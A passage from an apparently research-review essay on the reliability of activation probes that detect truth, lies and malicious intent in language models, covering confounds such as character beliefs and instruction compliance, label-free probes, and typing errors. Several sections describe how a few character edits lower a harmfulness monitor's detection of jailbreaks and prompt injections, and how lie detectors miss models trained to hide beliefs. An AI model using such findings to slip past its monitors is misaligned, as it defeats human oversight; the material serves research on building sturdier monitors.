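They then built three tests, each separating truth from one other thing the probe might track: probability, a character's belief, or compliance with instructions. In the probability test, the model saw a quiz whose earlier rounds rewarded wrong answers, which made another wrong answer more likely than a right one. In the belief test, the prompt described a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and left the model free to disagree. In the compliance test, the model was told to answer in square brackets, and the probe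 had to rank "(13)" above "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6.

The older truth probe in the comparison followed Marks and Tegmark and used affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish translations. von Klinski and colleagues improved it in steps. They moved the reading point to the token that ends the model's turn, then put the training statements into a chat format, and finally added "forced-opposite" questions. In these, the instructions tell the model always to answer "No" when the correct answer is "Yes", or the reverse. The researchers inserted both answers and labelled them by the facts. The instruction made the false answer more than 99% likely, so in these examples truth ran against both compliance and probability. The AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B were:

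| Truth probe | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Probability | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read at end of turn | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Plus chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Plus forced-opposite questions | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The final probe, which was also trained on statements about chemical elements, scored 0.980 and 0.976 on the character tests and again scored perfectly on the other three.

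On this model, most of the improvement on characters came from reading a different token, a change unrelated to the training labels. The forced-opposite questions added another 0.08 to 0.09. They had a far greater effect on compliance, turning an almost completely reversed ranking into a perfect one, which is unsurprising because the training set now contained the same kind of conflict as the test. The improvement on characters is better evidence that the probe tracked truth more closely, because no character appeared in its training data.

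Without the forced-opposite questions, a good score on one model did not predict a good score on another. With both replies under the character prompt, the chat-format probe scored 0.885 on Llama but 0.215 on Gemma 4 31B. The finished probe scored 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B.

On Llama, the older probe scored 0.982 when truth conflicted with probability and 0.070 when truth conflicted with compliance, so it wasn't simply measuring how probable an answer was. On Gemma 4, the corresponding scores were 0.592 and 0.514. The same method can evidently produce probes with different faults on different models.

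Von Klinski and colleagues also tested a probe that Cundy and Gleave had trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts. As expected from that training, its score barely dropped when both replies followed the character prompt, staying at or above 0.90 on all three models. But it scored 0.032 on Llama's compliance test, so matching the prompts had removed only one of the probe's shortcuts.

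The finished probe also has weaknesses, and it performed worst on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUC for a Harry Potter wizard was 0.693 when both replies were under the character prompt. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about these widely described worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one. They also calculated the AUC separately for each character and averaged the results, which gives little evidence about whether one fixed threshold would work for all 15.

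Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that characters had less influence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures and measured the model's truth scores on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Scores for falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, rose by only 0.05. Scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a version of the model that researchers had deliberately made broadly harmful.

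The two findings are compatible. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, while von Klinski and colleagues tested what the model itself said in character. The outdated beliefs also scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. That is well above the average falsehood, possibly because so much old text asserts these beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear, or how coherent it is, instead of belief.

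### Probes that learn without labels

If the labels are the problem, a probe that needs none might avoid it. Burns and colleagues proposed one called contrast-consistent search. For each question, the model reads one version ending in "yes" and another ending in "no", and the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

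The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one version is true. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. The hope was that few things in a model besides truth would behave so consistently.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy this formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". A probe could give every Banana question p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and every Shed question the reverse. Both terms would then be zero for every question, whatever the correct answers were. When Farquhar and colleagues added these words at random to film reviews, a substantial share of the trained probes identified the word with 100% accuracy and the reviewer's opinion no better than chance.

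They got a similar result with a more realistic distraction. They told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of what the review said. In another experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general outlook, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the questions that outlook affected. Levinstein and Herrmann had also tried the method on plain facts and their negations, and got accuracies of 50% to 57%. Their probes had mostly learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

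Agreement with the user is a more likely distraction in practice, because chat models are prone to it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when a model repeats a user's false claim despite giving the right answer to a neutral prompt. In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues added user opinions to maths solutions so that agreement with the user was unrelated to correctness. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the accuracy of every method they tried, including probes trained on labelled examples of simple number comparisons. Changing the tense of a sentence had little effect. A distraction seems to reduce accuracy in proportion to how prominent it is in the activations.

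An early experiment provides some evidence against this view. Researchers trained contrast-consistent probes on ordinary prompts, froze them, and then gave the models misleading prompts. When the prompt began by requesting incorrect answers, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, an older question-answering model, fell from 85% to 27%, while the probe's accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. The probe and the model gave different answers to 70% of the questions, and the probe was correct in 86% of those cases, compared with about half of such cases on ordinary prompts. For this model, at least, the probe's output depended on something other than the answer the instructions asked for.

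Probes on the other models were less consistent. Putting a wrong answer before the question lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa and all its probes to below 31%. UnifiedQA also differs from current chat models in having a separate part for reading the prompt, and Burns and colleagues' method had worked unusually well on it. They reported 84.8% accuracy on UnifiedQA and 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in their study built like today's chat models.

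The UnifiedQA result is consistent with the one about Alice. Her opinion varied between reviews and was present during training, so a probe could learn it as if it were the answer, whereas the request for wrong answers is the same for every question and the frozen probe had never trained on it.

### What better training data can cure

Once researchers know what a probe confuses with truth, they can correct it by adding correctly labelled examples in which the two differ. Negated statements fix much of the trouble with "not", and forced-opposite questions help separate truth from obedience to an instruction. The examples can be simple. von Klinski and colleagues used facts about cities, translations and chemical elements, and the benefit carried over to astrologers and conspiracy theorists.

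Confusions that nobody has identified are harder to deal with. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) proposed a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers that follow-up question. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests on Gemma 4, it scored 0.99 or better against probability, character belief and compliance, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the character prompt. Something the first three tests did not identify was reversing its ranking. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) suggests that a probe may also confuse truth with how settled an answer is. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the score of a frozen probe for correct answers rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. The effect did not hold up on new questions for four other models.

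Jayabahu's remedy needs examples in which the model is known to be lying, and a developer who has not yet caught a model lying has none. Developers can prompt a model to lie instead, but those examples may be a poor substitute. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models. But every activation-based detector did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. The probes may have learned to detect the prompt, or the extra training may have changed the activations, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

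The same uncertainty applies to truths that people do not know, where Levinstein and Herrmann's objection still stands. Correct expert labels cannot distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what experts accept. The two differ only where the experts are wrong or have no view, which is where a truth probe would be most useful. Better labels also cannot help when the activations change, as they may in a model trained against an honesty probe or on misspelt text. For misspelt text, the relevant test is to refit the probe.

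## The case that the model's activations shift with surface form

In the two explanations so far, the training data let a probe learn the wrong thing. A third is that the probe may have learned the right thing, but the activation it reads has shifted. Activations depend on how a text is written as well as what it means, so a typing error or an odd word order could change the probe's score.

When a probe fails on misspelt text, the signal it relies on may have moved to a different direction in the activations or become weaker. Suppose an activation has two entries, and correctly spelt true statements lie near (2, 0) and false ones near (−2, 0), so that the weights (1, 0) separate them. If misspelling moves the true statements to (0, 2) and the false ones to (0, −2), the old weights score everything near 0, but a probe refitted on misspelt text will learn the weights (0, 1) and work as well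 as before. If misspelling instead moves the two groups to (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), the ordinary variation between statements will be much larger than the difference between the groups, and refitting will hardly help.

A transfer test can't tell these cases apart. The honesty direction that failed on paraphrases in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* did about equally badly whether the paraphrase replaced words, rearranged the sentence or translated it into another language and back, but the study did not refit it. (It was also an unusual honesty direction, since it separated two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on wrong ones.)

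### Wording leaves a mark on every activation

Even a trivial edit to a text changes the model's activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for the design most current language models use, two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Exceptions require weight settings that a model has zero probability of reaching if it starts from random weights and trains in the usual way. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two texts with the same activation. However, the theorem sets no minimum distance between activations, and a shift that is tiny or perpendicular to the probe's weights has little or no effect on the probe's output.

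The shift can be very large when the form changes completely. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B the same logic-circuit problems in 15 notations, from plain English to matrices and nested code. They averaged each problem's activations over its tokens. At the last layer, differences between notations accounted for 96.8% of the variance, and differences between problems accounted for the remaining 3.2%.

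That comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary rewording, because a matrix and a paragraph share few tokens, while the problems were all random circuits of similar size with little content to distinguish them. The notation also affected how well models solved the problems. GPT-5-chat got every answer right in four notations and about 20% right in four others.

A probe uses only one direction, so 3.2% of the variance may be enough for it to work. Researchers therefore have to check whether a probe can still separate the labels, not just measure how far the activations have moved.

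### Refitting truth probes on garbled statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran this check for truth on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One of their four datasets was Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple true and false sentences. The other three were MMLU (school and professional subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), with each question joined to a right or wrong answer.

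They altered the statements in several ways:

- one to five mistyped characters
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5
- reversed clause order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, which reverses the truth of a statement where the other changes should preserve it.

To put such different changes on one scale, they measured how unfamiliar each altered dataset was to the model, using perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

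exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token in turn and Σ adds up the logarithms. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and more surprising text has a higher value. Haller and colleagues could check this measure on OLMo, because its training data is public. Versions of the simple sentences with higher perplexity contained fewer of the word sequences that are common in that data, with a correlation of −0.69.

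They then trained new probes on each altered version, over 2,000 in all, and tested them on held-out statements altered in the same way. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's. All read the activation at the statement's last token. As a third method, the researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "correct". For each model and method, they fitted a line to AUC against perplexity. A steeper downward slope means the method is more fragile.

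On Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on the simple sentences and got worse as the text became less familiar. The linear probe's slope was −0.46 on the simple sentences, −0.42 on TruthfulQA, −0.87 on OpenBookQA and −1.89 on MMLU. The slope was steepest on Llama 3.1 70B, at −0.98 to −3.35. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised, but several are steeper than −1, which can't happen if both variables are scaled by their own spread. The slopes are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much a given edit lowers AUC.

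The linear slopes for the two Gemma models ranged from −0.11 to zero. This could mean that the models' activations are robust, or that the linear probes performed so poorly on Gemma from the start that their performance had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because of this second problem, since its AUC on the original sentences was only 0.59.

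### Unfamiliarity does not explain everything

Haller and colleagues concluded that how models represent truth depends on how closely a statement resembles their training data. The results for typing errors, stray punctuation and reversed clauses fit this account, since the edits that raised perplexity most also lowered the AUC most. But edits that garble a sentence more will raise perplexity and lower the AUC anyway, so the pattern does not show that unfamiliarity causes the drop.

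Translation is an exception to the pattern. French and Spanish versions of the simple sentences had about the same perplexity as the English originals, yet the AUC fell further than their perplexity would suggest. Some of the drop may be due to translation mistakes, which could make a true statement false. If those mistakes don't explain all of it, a probe can lose accuracy on ordinary text.

Probes were also no more fragile on unfamiliar topics. Haller and colleagues compared the subjects in MMLU using the neural probe on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that its AUC fell little on some less familiar topics, such as electrical engineering. That example is weak evidence, because the AUC on electrical engineering was only 0.64 to begin with. History is more informative. The probe started at 0.83 on both world history and European history and had slopes of about −2, compared with −0.57 for sociology,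 where it started at 0.80. The history questions were also about ten times as long as the sociology ones, so their length may explain the steeper slopes.

When Haller and colleagues trained and tested probes on negated statements, neither the linear nor the neural probe lost any AUC. The model's activations evidently still separated true from false after negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier classifier did badly on negated statements because of what it had learned. This doesn't show that one direction works for both negated and affirmative statements, because a probe trained only on negated statements could use a direction that would rank affirmative ones backwards.

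### The model may be less sure too

If a statement is so garbled that the model can't tell whether it is true, a truth probe ought to give an uncertain score. The probe would then be reporting the model's state correctly, even though the fact itself had not changed. Haller and colleagues' third method offers a way to check, because it measures the model's own verdict on the same altered statements. These are the slopes for the larger models whose probes clearly declined:

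| Model | Linear probe, simple sentences | Model's verdict, simple sentences | Linear probe, MMLU | Model's verdict, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.71 | −1.13 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.64 | −1.89 | −1.95 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.39 | −1.46 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −0.37 | −3.35 | −0.92 |

In the first four models, the verdict got worse about as fast as the probe did, or faster, as one would expect if garbling made the model itself less able to judge the statements. But the verdict is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. It also got worse under negation, which did not harm the probes.

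In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, the model's verdict degraded much less than the probe did, so the model could apparently still judge many statements that the probe could no longer classify correctly. The standard errors are large (0.26 for the probe on the simple sentences and 1.17 on MMLU), and this is only one model. The researchers also chose the layer that worked best on the original text, and a different layer might have worked better on the altered text.

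Haller and colleagues tried to rule out the model's ignorance as the cause of the decline by keeping only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The decline was no gentler on these questions than on the full set, with slopes of −0.67 and −0.53 respectively for the neural probe, and −0.67 and −0.59 for the model's verdict. They did not report this comparison for the linear probe. They concluded that a correct answer on a benchmark doesn't imply a robust representation.

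But the model had answered the questions in their original form, and it may not have been able to answer the garbled ones. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) measured how much a typo can reduce accuracy. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. For each model, they selected definitions it got right, then inserted one wrong character into the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 93% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 95% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

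These errors were severe because the researchers put them in the word that mattered most to the answer. Still, they show that a model that can answer a clean question can't always answer it when it contains an error. Larger models were less affected, so it is harder to attribute the 70B probe's steep decline to the model failing to process the question correctly.

Tsuji and colleagues also studied how models recover from errors. They identified the 0.5% of neurons (individual units inside each layer) that responded most strongly to typing errors and switched them off. On the smallest Gemma model, accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do not deal only with errors. The experiment suggests that models repair misspelt words over many layers,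 using the surrounding text. If so, a probe's accuracy may depend on whether the repair has finished by the layer and token the probe reads.

Typing errors also lower accuracy on longer tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in up to 12 languages with realistic keyboard slips. With one error for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to about 45. With seven errors for every ten words, their score on maths problems fell from about 40 to about 27. The lower error rate hardly affected performance on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

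The researchers in that study kept the errors out of numbers, because a changed digit changes the question. Haller and colleagues report no such safeguard. A mistyped date can turn a true statement into a false one that is still labeled "true", and a perfect truth probe would then be marked wrong. This becomes more likely as the number of errors rises, so it may account for part of the slope.

The refit results therefore show that truth becomes harder to read from the last token of garbled statements. They don't show how much of the loss is due to wrong labels, how much to a less certain model, and how much to information that the model still has in a form the probe can't read. (They also assume that the probes were reading truth to begin with, and not something that usually accompanies it.)

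### How far the effect of one typing error reaches

The effect of surface form is easier to study for intent than for truth, because a few typing errors seldom hide what a user wants. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied probes that separate malicious messages from benign ones, and measured where in a message an error disturbs the activations. They replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, then compared activations with and without the error at four layers of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

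At the mistyped token, the activation rotated by 43° to 56° on average and kept almost the same length. The rotation shrank quickly over the following tokens, and about ten tokens later it was below 15% of its original size in the deepest layer tested in each of the three models.

The 43° to 56° figure compares activations for two different tokens, so it is less alarming than it sounds. A model given "Crance" instead of "France" has a different input at that position, and its activation there should differ. David and colleagues chose errors that left the number of tokens unchanged, so the angle doesn't come from splitting a word differently. But it includes the ordinary difference between one token and another, which they did not measure.

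The end of the user's message makes for a fairer comparison, since the token there is the same in both versions. It is also where their basic probe reads. On Llama's last layer, they found these turns:

| Error | Distance from the end of the message | Turn at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped letter | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Full stop in place of question mark | 1 token | 7.9° |
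| Most disruptive punctuation change tested | 1 token | 26.4° |
| Entirely different prompt | – | 34.6° |

An error in the middle of a long message hardly changes the final activation, but one in the final punctuation can change it almost as much as replacing the whole prompt. Short messages are more sensitive to errors because every word is near the end. A single wrong letter in "What is the capital of France?" rotated the final activation by 44.2°, although Llama still answered "Paris".

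### What a few typing errors do to detection

The effect of these turns on a probe depends on whether they move activations along the probe's weights. To test this, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's last layer, using 168,440 messages from 29 datasets. The malicious messages included harmful requests, jailbreaks, scams and prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions). They then made an average of 3.3 character edits to each test message, mostly near the end. The edits were mistyped letters, a misplaced capital and changes in punctuation.

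The detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and from 99.5% to 96.7% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925.

Changing the threshold does not fix this, because the 85.4% figure already uses a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the altered messages. The loss comes from changes in how malicious and benign messages rank against each other. Most scores barely changed. The median change for malicious messages was close to zero, but one in twenty lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

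A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points of detection, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe. If the edits had only made the boundary between the classes curved instead of flat, the network might have lost less. But neither classifier had trained on misspelt text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the information was gone. David and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deliberate misspelling lowered the accuracy of harmfulness probes.

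The paper describes the result as "Behavior holds; representation moves", meaning that the model understands the message and only the probe fails. To check this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the three models' replies to clean and altered versions of 100 other prompts. It judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but that the replies were equivalent in only 76.6%. Equivalent replies had to match in content, depth and whether the model complied.

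These averages combine two levels of damage. With the few edits used above, the replies were equivalent in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and whether the prompt was malicious. In a harsher test, with a typing error in every second word, the range was 50% to 76%. Among the 294 malicious pairs, 15 changed from refusal to compliance, mostly in the harsher test, and 12 changed from compliance to refusal.

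The slogan fits light errors much better than heavy ones. With light errors, Llama understood the same intent in 98% to 100% of cases, so misunderstanding can explain little of the 12-point drop in detection. This comparison is approximate because the judged prompts came from only two of the 29 datasets. With heavy errors, the model's behaviour also changed, so a shift in a probe's score may reflect a real change in how the model treats the request.

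### What the remedies reveal about the cause

David and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy. They pooled activations from many tokens, trained the probe on text with errors in it, and read the activation a little later. Each one works only if the damage has a particular form, so the results help to locate the fault. The table gives the detection lost to typing errors, in percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate:

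| Probe | A few edits near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Neural, weighted by learned attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Neural, highest values across tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Linear, last token, trained with errors | 3.7 | not reported |
| Linear, read after added text | 0.6 | not reported |

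The first row suggests that position matters. The plain probe's performance fell more from about three edits near the end of the message than from errors in half of the words. This is easier to explain if errors mainly disturb the model's representation of nearby tokens than if they damage its representation of the whole message.

The results for pooled probes support the same interpretation. These probes were trained only on clean text, yet edits near the end lowered their performance by less than a point, because most of the tokens they read were undisturbed. When errors were everywhere, most tokens were no longer clean, and probes that took a plain average over all tokens lost 16.8 points. Probes that could give some tokens more weight than others lost about 4. Some of that remaining loss may not come from the probes, because the model's own replies often changed in this test.

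The probe's training data was partly at fault, as it was for probes that learned vocabulary or obedience to instructions. David and colleagues kept the linear probe at the last token but added random combinations of typing errors to its training text. This recovered 8.4 of the 12 lost points, and detection on clean messages stayed at 97.5%. A single set of weights could therefore work for both clean and misspelt messages. The original probe had not found those weights because its clean training text did not penalize the use of directions that typing errors disturb. The errors in training were of much the same kinds as those in the test, so unfamiliar ones might do more damage.

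The probe performed best when it read an activation later in the input. After the user's message, the system adds a fixed passage of about 30 tokens, and the probe reads the activation at the end of it. The system then discards the passage so it doesn't affect the answer. David and colleagues retrained the probe at this position on clean text only. The retrained probe caught 99.3% of clean malicious messages and 98.7% of altered ones.

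This is strong evidence that light errors do not destroy the information about intent, because a probe trained on clean text could still read it 30 tokens later. But distance may not be the only reason the probe still worked. Putting the passage in a separate system message instead of the user's message roughly halved the disturbance that remained at the same distance. The extra tokens also give the model more processing to work out what the message means, and detection improved on clean messages too.

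The result also casts some doubt on the strongest reading of Haller and colleagues' work. Their probes read the last token of the statement, where errors disturb a short text most, and stray punctuation was sometimes only a few characters away. Some of the truth signal that seemed to collapse may have been readable a few tokens later, but they did not test this. Intent may also be easier to recover than truth, because it usually depends on the whole message, while the truth of a statement can depend on a single mistyped name.

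David and colleagues also left each dataset out of training in turn and evaluated the probe on it, and their remedies worked less well on this unfamiliar data. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign messages, the later reading raised average detection on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%. It did not reduce the loss from typing errors, which averaged 4.5 points with the added passage and 3.5 without it. Results varied widely between datasets. On two of them the plain probe detected under 3% of attacks on clean text, so errors could barely lower its detection rate, while on another the rate fell from 82.4% to 71.2%.

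In the same test, typing errors cut the plain probe's detection from 97.4% to 85.4% on familiar kinds of message, but on clean messages from unfamiliar datasets it detected an average of only 38.9%. Activations do shift with surface form, and a probe that reads a single token near an error can miss an attack as a result. However, a probe is likely to miss far more attacks of a kind it wasn't trained on, even without typing errors.

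## The case that probes rely on real but fragile features

A probe may also make errors because it learned a pattern that does predict harmfulness or truth, even in new text, but that a small edit can reverse. If so, collecting more ordinary examples won't help much, because the pattern predicts the label in those too. This idea comes from research on images.

### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In an image, changing each pixel by a few of its 255 brightness levels can be too faint to notice. The change can still make a network that had recognised a dog classify it as a cat with high confidence. Alterations computed for one network often fool others with a different design. Many researchers treated this behaviour as a malfunction caused by overfitting or by the large number of pixels.

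*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks fooled by adversarial examples are behaving as they were trained to. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see, and an attacker can change those patterns without people noticing.

Their definitions make this precise. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

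E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes to x. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, so an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, but adversarial training does, because it trains the network on images altered to raise its error as much as the allowed changes can.

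### Two artificial datasets

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training images but not the training method. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a nine-class selection of animal pictures from the larger ImageNet collection.

They built one dataset to contain only robust features. Starting from an adversarially trained network, they took each training image and a second, unrelated one, then adjusted the pixels of the second until the network's next-to-last layer responded to it much as it had to the first. The adjusted image got the first image's label. A pattern that the robust network ignored should then have no connection with the labels. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. These are the results on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, with two sizes of attack:

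| How the network was trained | No attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing the pictures alone bought a good deal of robustness, so the vulnerability can't come only from the training method.

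For the other dataset, the researchers picked a new label at random for each image and altered the image faintly until an ordinary network gave it that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", and nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Networks trained only on this data still correctly classified 63.3% of real CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would get 10%. On the animal pictures, they reached 87.9%.

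With random labels, some visible pattern could still have affected the result. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a fixed rule that gave all the images of one class the same wrong label. What people can see in the pictures now consistently indicated the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animal images, so the faint alterations must have contained something that predicts the class in real photographs.

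This also suggests why attacks transfer. If networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile features, a change to those features fools all of them. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the fixed-rule dataset were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network.

### What the objections leave standing

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed some that don't. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is. They attacked one network, then showed the altered images to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They divided the resulting change in the four networks' average output by the usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means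 the other networks also respond to the image as if it belonged to the wrong class. A value near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of the attacked network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug.

On CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by one brightness level. The share fell to 40% at three levels, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. So very faint attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly change features that other networks share.

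They also repeated the relabelling experiments and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. When they used only examples built not to transfer, as Nakkiran had, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. So the original result holds for one kind of adversarial example and fails for the other. (Four networks with the same design and training data might share a quirk as well, so transfer is better evidence against a one-network bug than it is for a feature of the world.)

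Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute that non-robust features are useful in general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they rebuilt CIFAR-10 from robust networks and again from ordinary ones, then trained new networks on each version using four methods. One method used labels. The other three used only the images, and learned by matching altered copies, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. Linear probes then measured how well the new networks' activations separated the classes. Robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy obtained from the original images with every method. Non-robust features did well with labels but kept only 31% with one of the other methods. Attacks also transferred well between network designs but poorly between ways of learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

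This finding weakens the argument less than the paper's title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues' argument requires only that the features predict labels for a classifier trained on labels, and they do. A harmfulness probe is such a classifier, but it relies on activations that a language model developed mostly by predicting text, without labels. Fragile features of the kind found in image classifiers may be scarcer in those activations, or the fragile features there may just be different, since Li and colleagues found that the label-free methods they tested had non-robust features of their own.

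The robust dataset has held up less well than the mislabelled one. A network trained on Crawford and colleagues' version of it had 2.0% accuracy against an eight-level attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and had gone back to using fragile features. One reason may be that robust and fragile features are hard to separate. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks on mislabelled pictures, where only fragile features help, and tested them on animal pictures rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy would have been 11%. It was 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with the fixed rule, though on CIFAR-10 the fixed-rule result was barely above chance. Springer and colleagues suggest that a fragile feature may respond to a detail such as the texture of a dog's nose,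 which is part of what makes the picture a dog but is small enough to change without anyone noticing.

### From pictures to probes

The definitions carry over to a probe with little alteration. The input x is now a text, Δ(x) is the set of property-preserving edits to it, and the feature is the projection w·h(x), scaled as before, where h(x) is the activation the probe reads. The probe's direction is robustly useful if

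E[min over x′ in Δ(x) of y·f(x′)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

with x′ standing for an edited version of the text.

Suppose the activation has two entries. The first is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is the better predictor of y. Rewording the input can't change the first entry but can shift the second by up to 2 in either direction. The first entry's usefulness, as defined above, is 0.71 both before and after the worst edit, while the second's falls from 0.89 to −0.89.

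Logistic regression trained on plenty of ordinary text weights each entry by its mean divided by its variance. This gives w = (1, 4), so the fragile entry gets four times the weight of the stable one.

| Probe | Ordinary text | Worst allowed edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, w = (1, 4) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Difference of means, w = (1, 1) | 96.3% | 50% |
| Stable entry only, w = (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

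The probe in the first row was trained correctly. No other linear probe would do better on ordinary text, and training on more of it would not change the weights. The difference of means does somewhat better under attack only because it does not account for how noisy each entry is.

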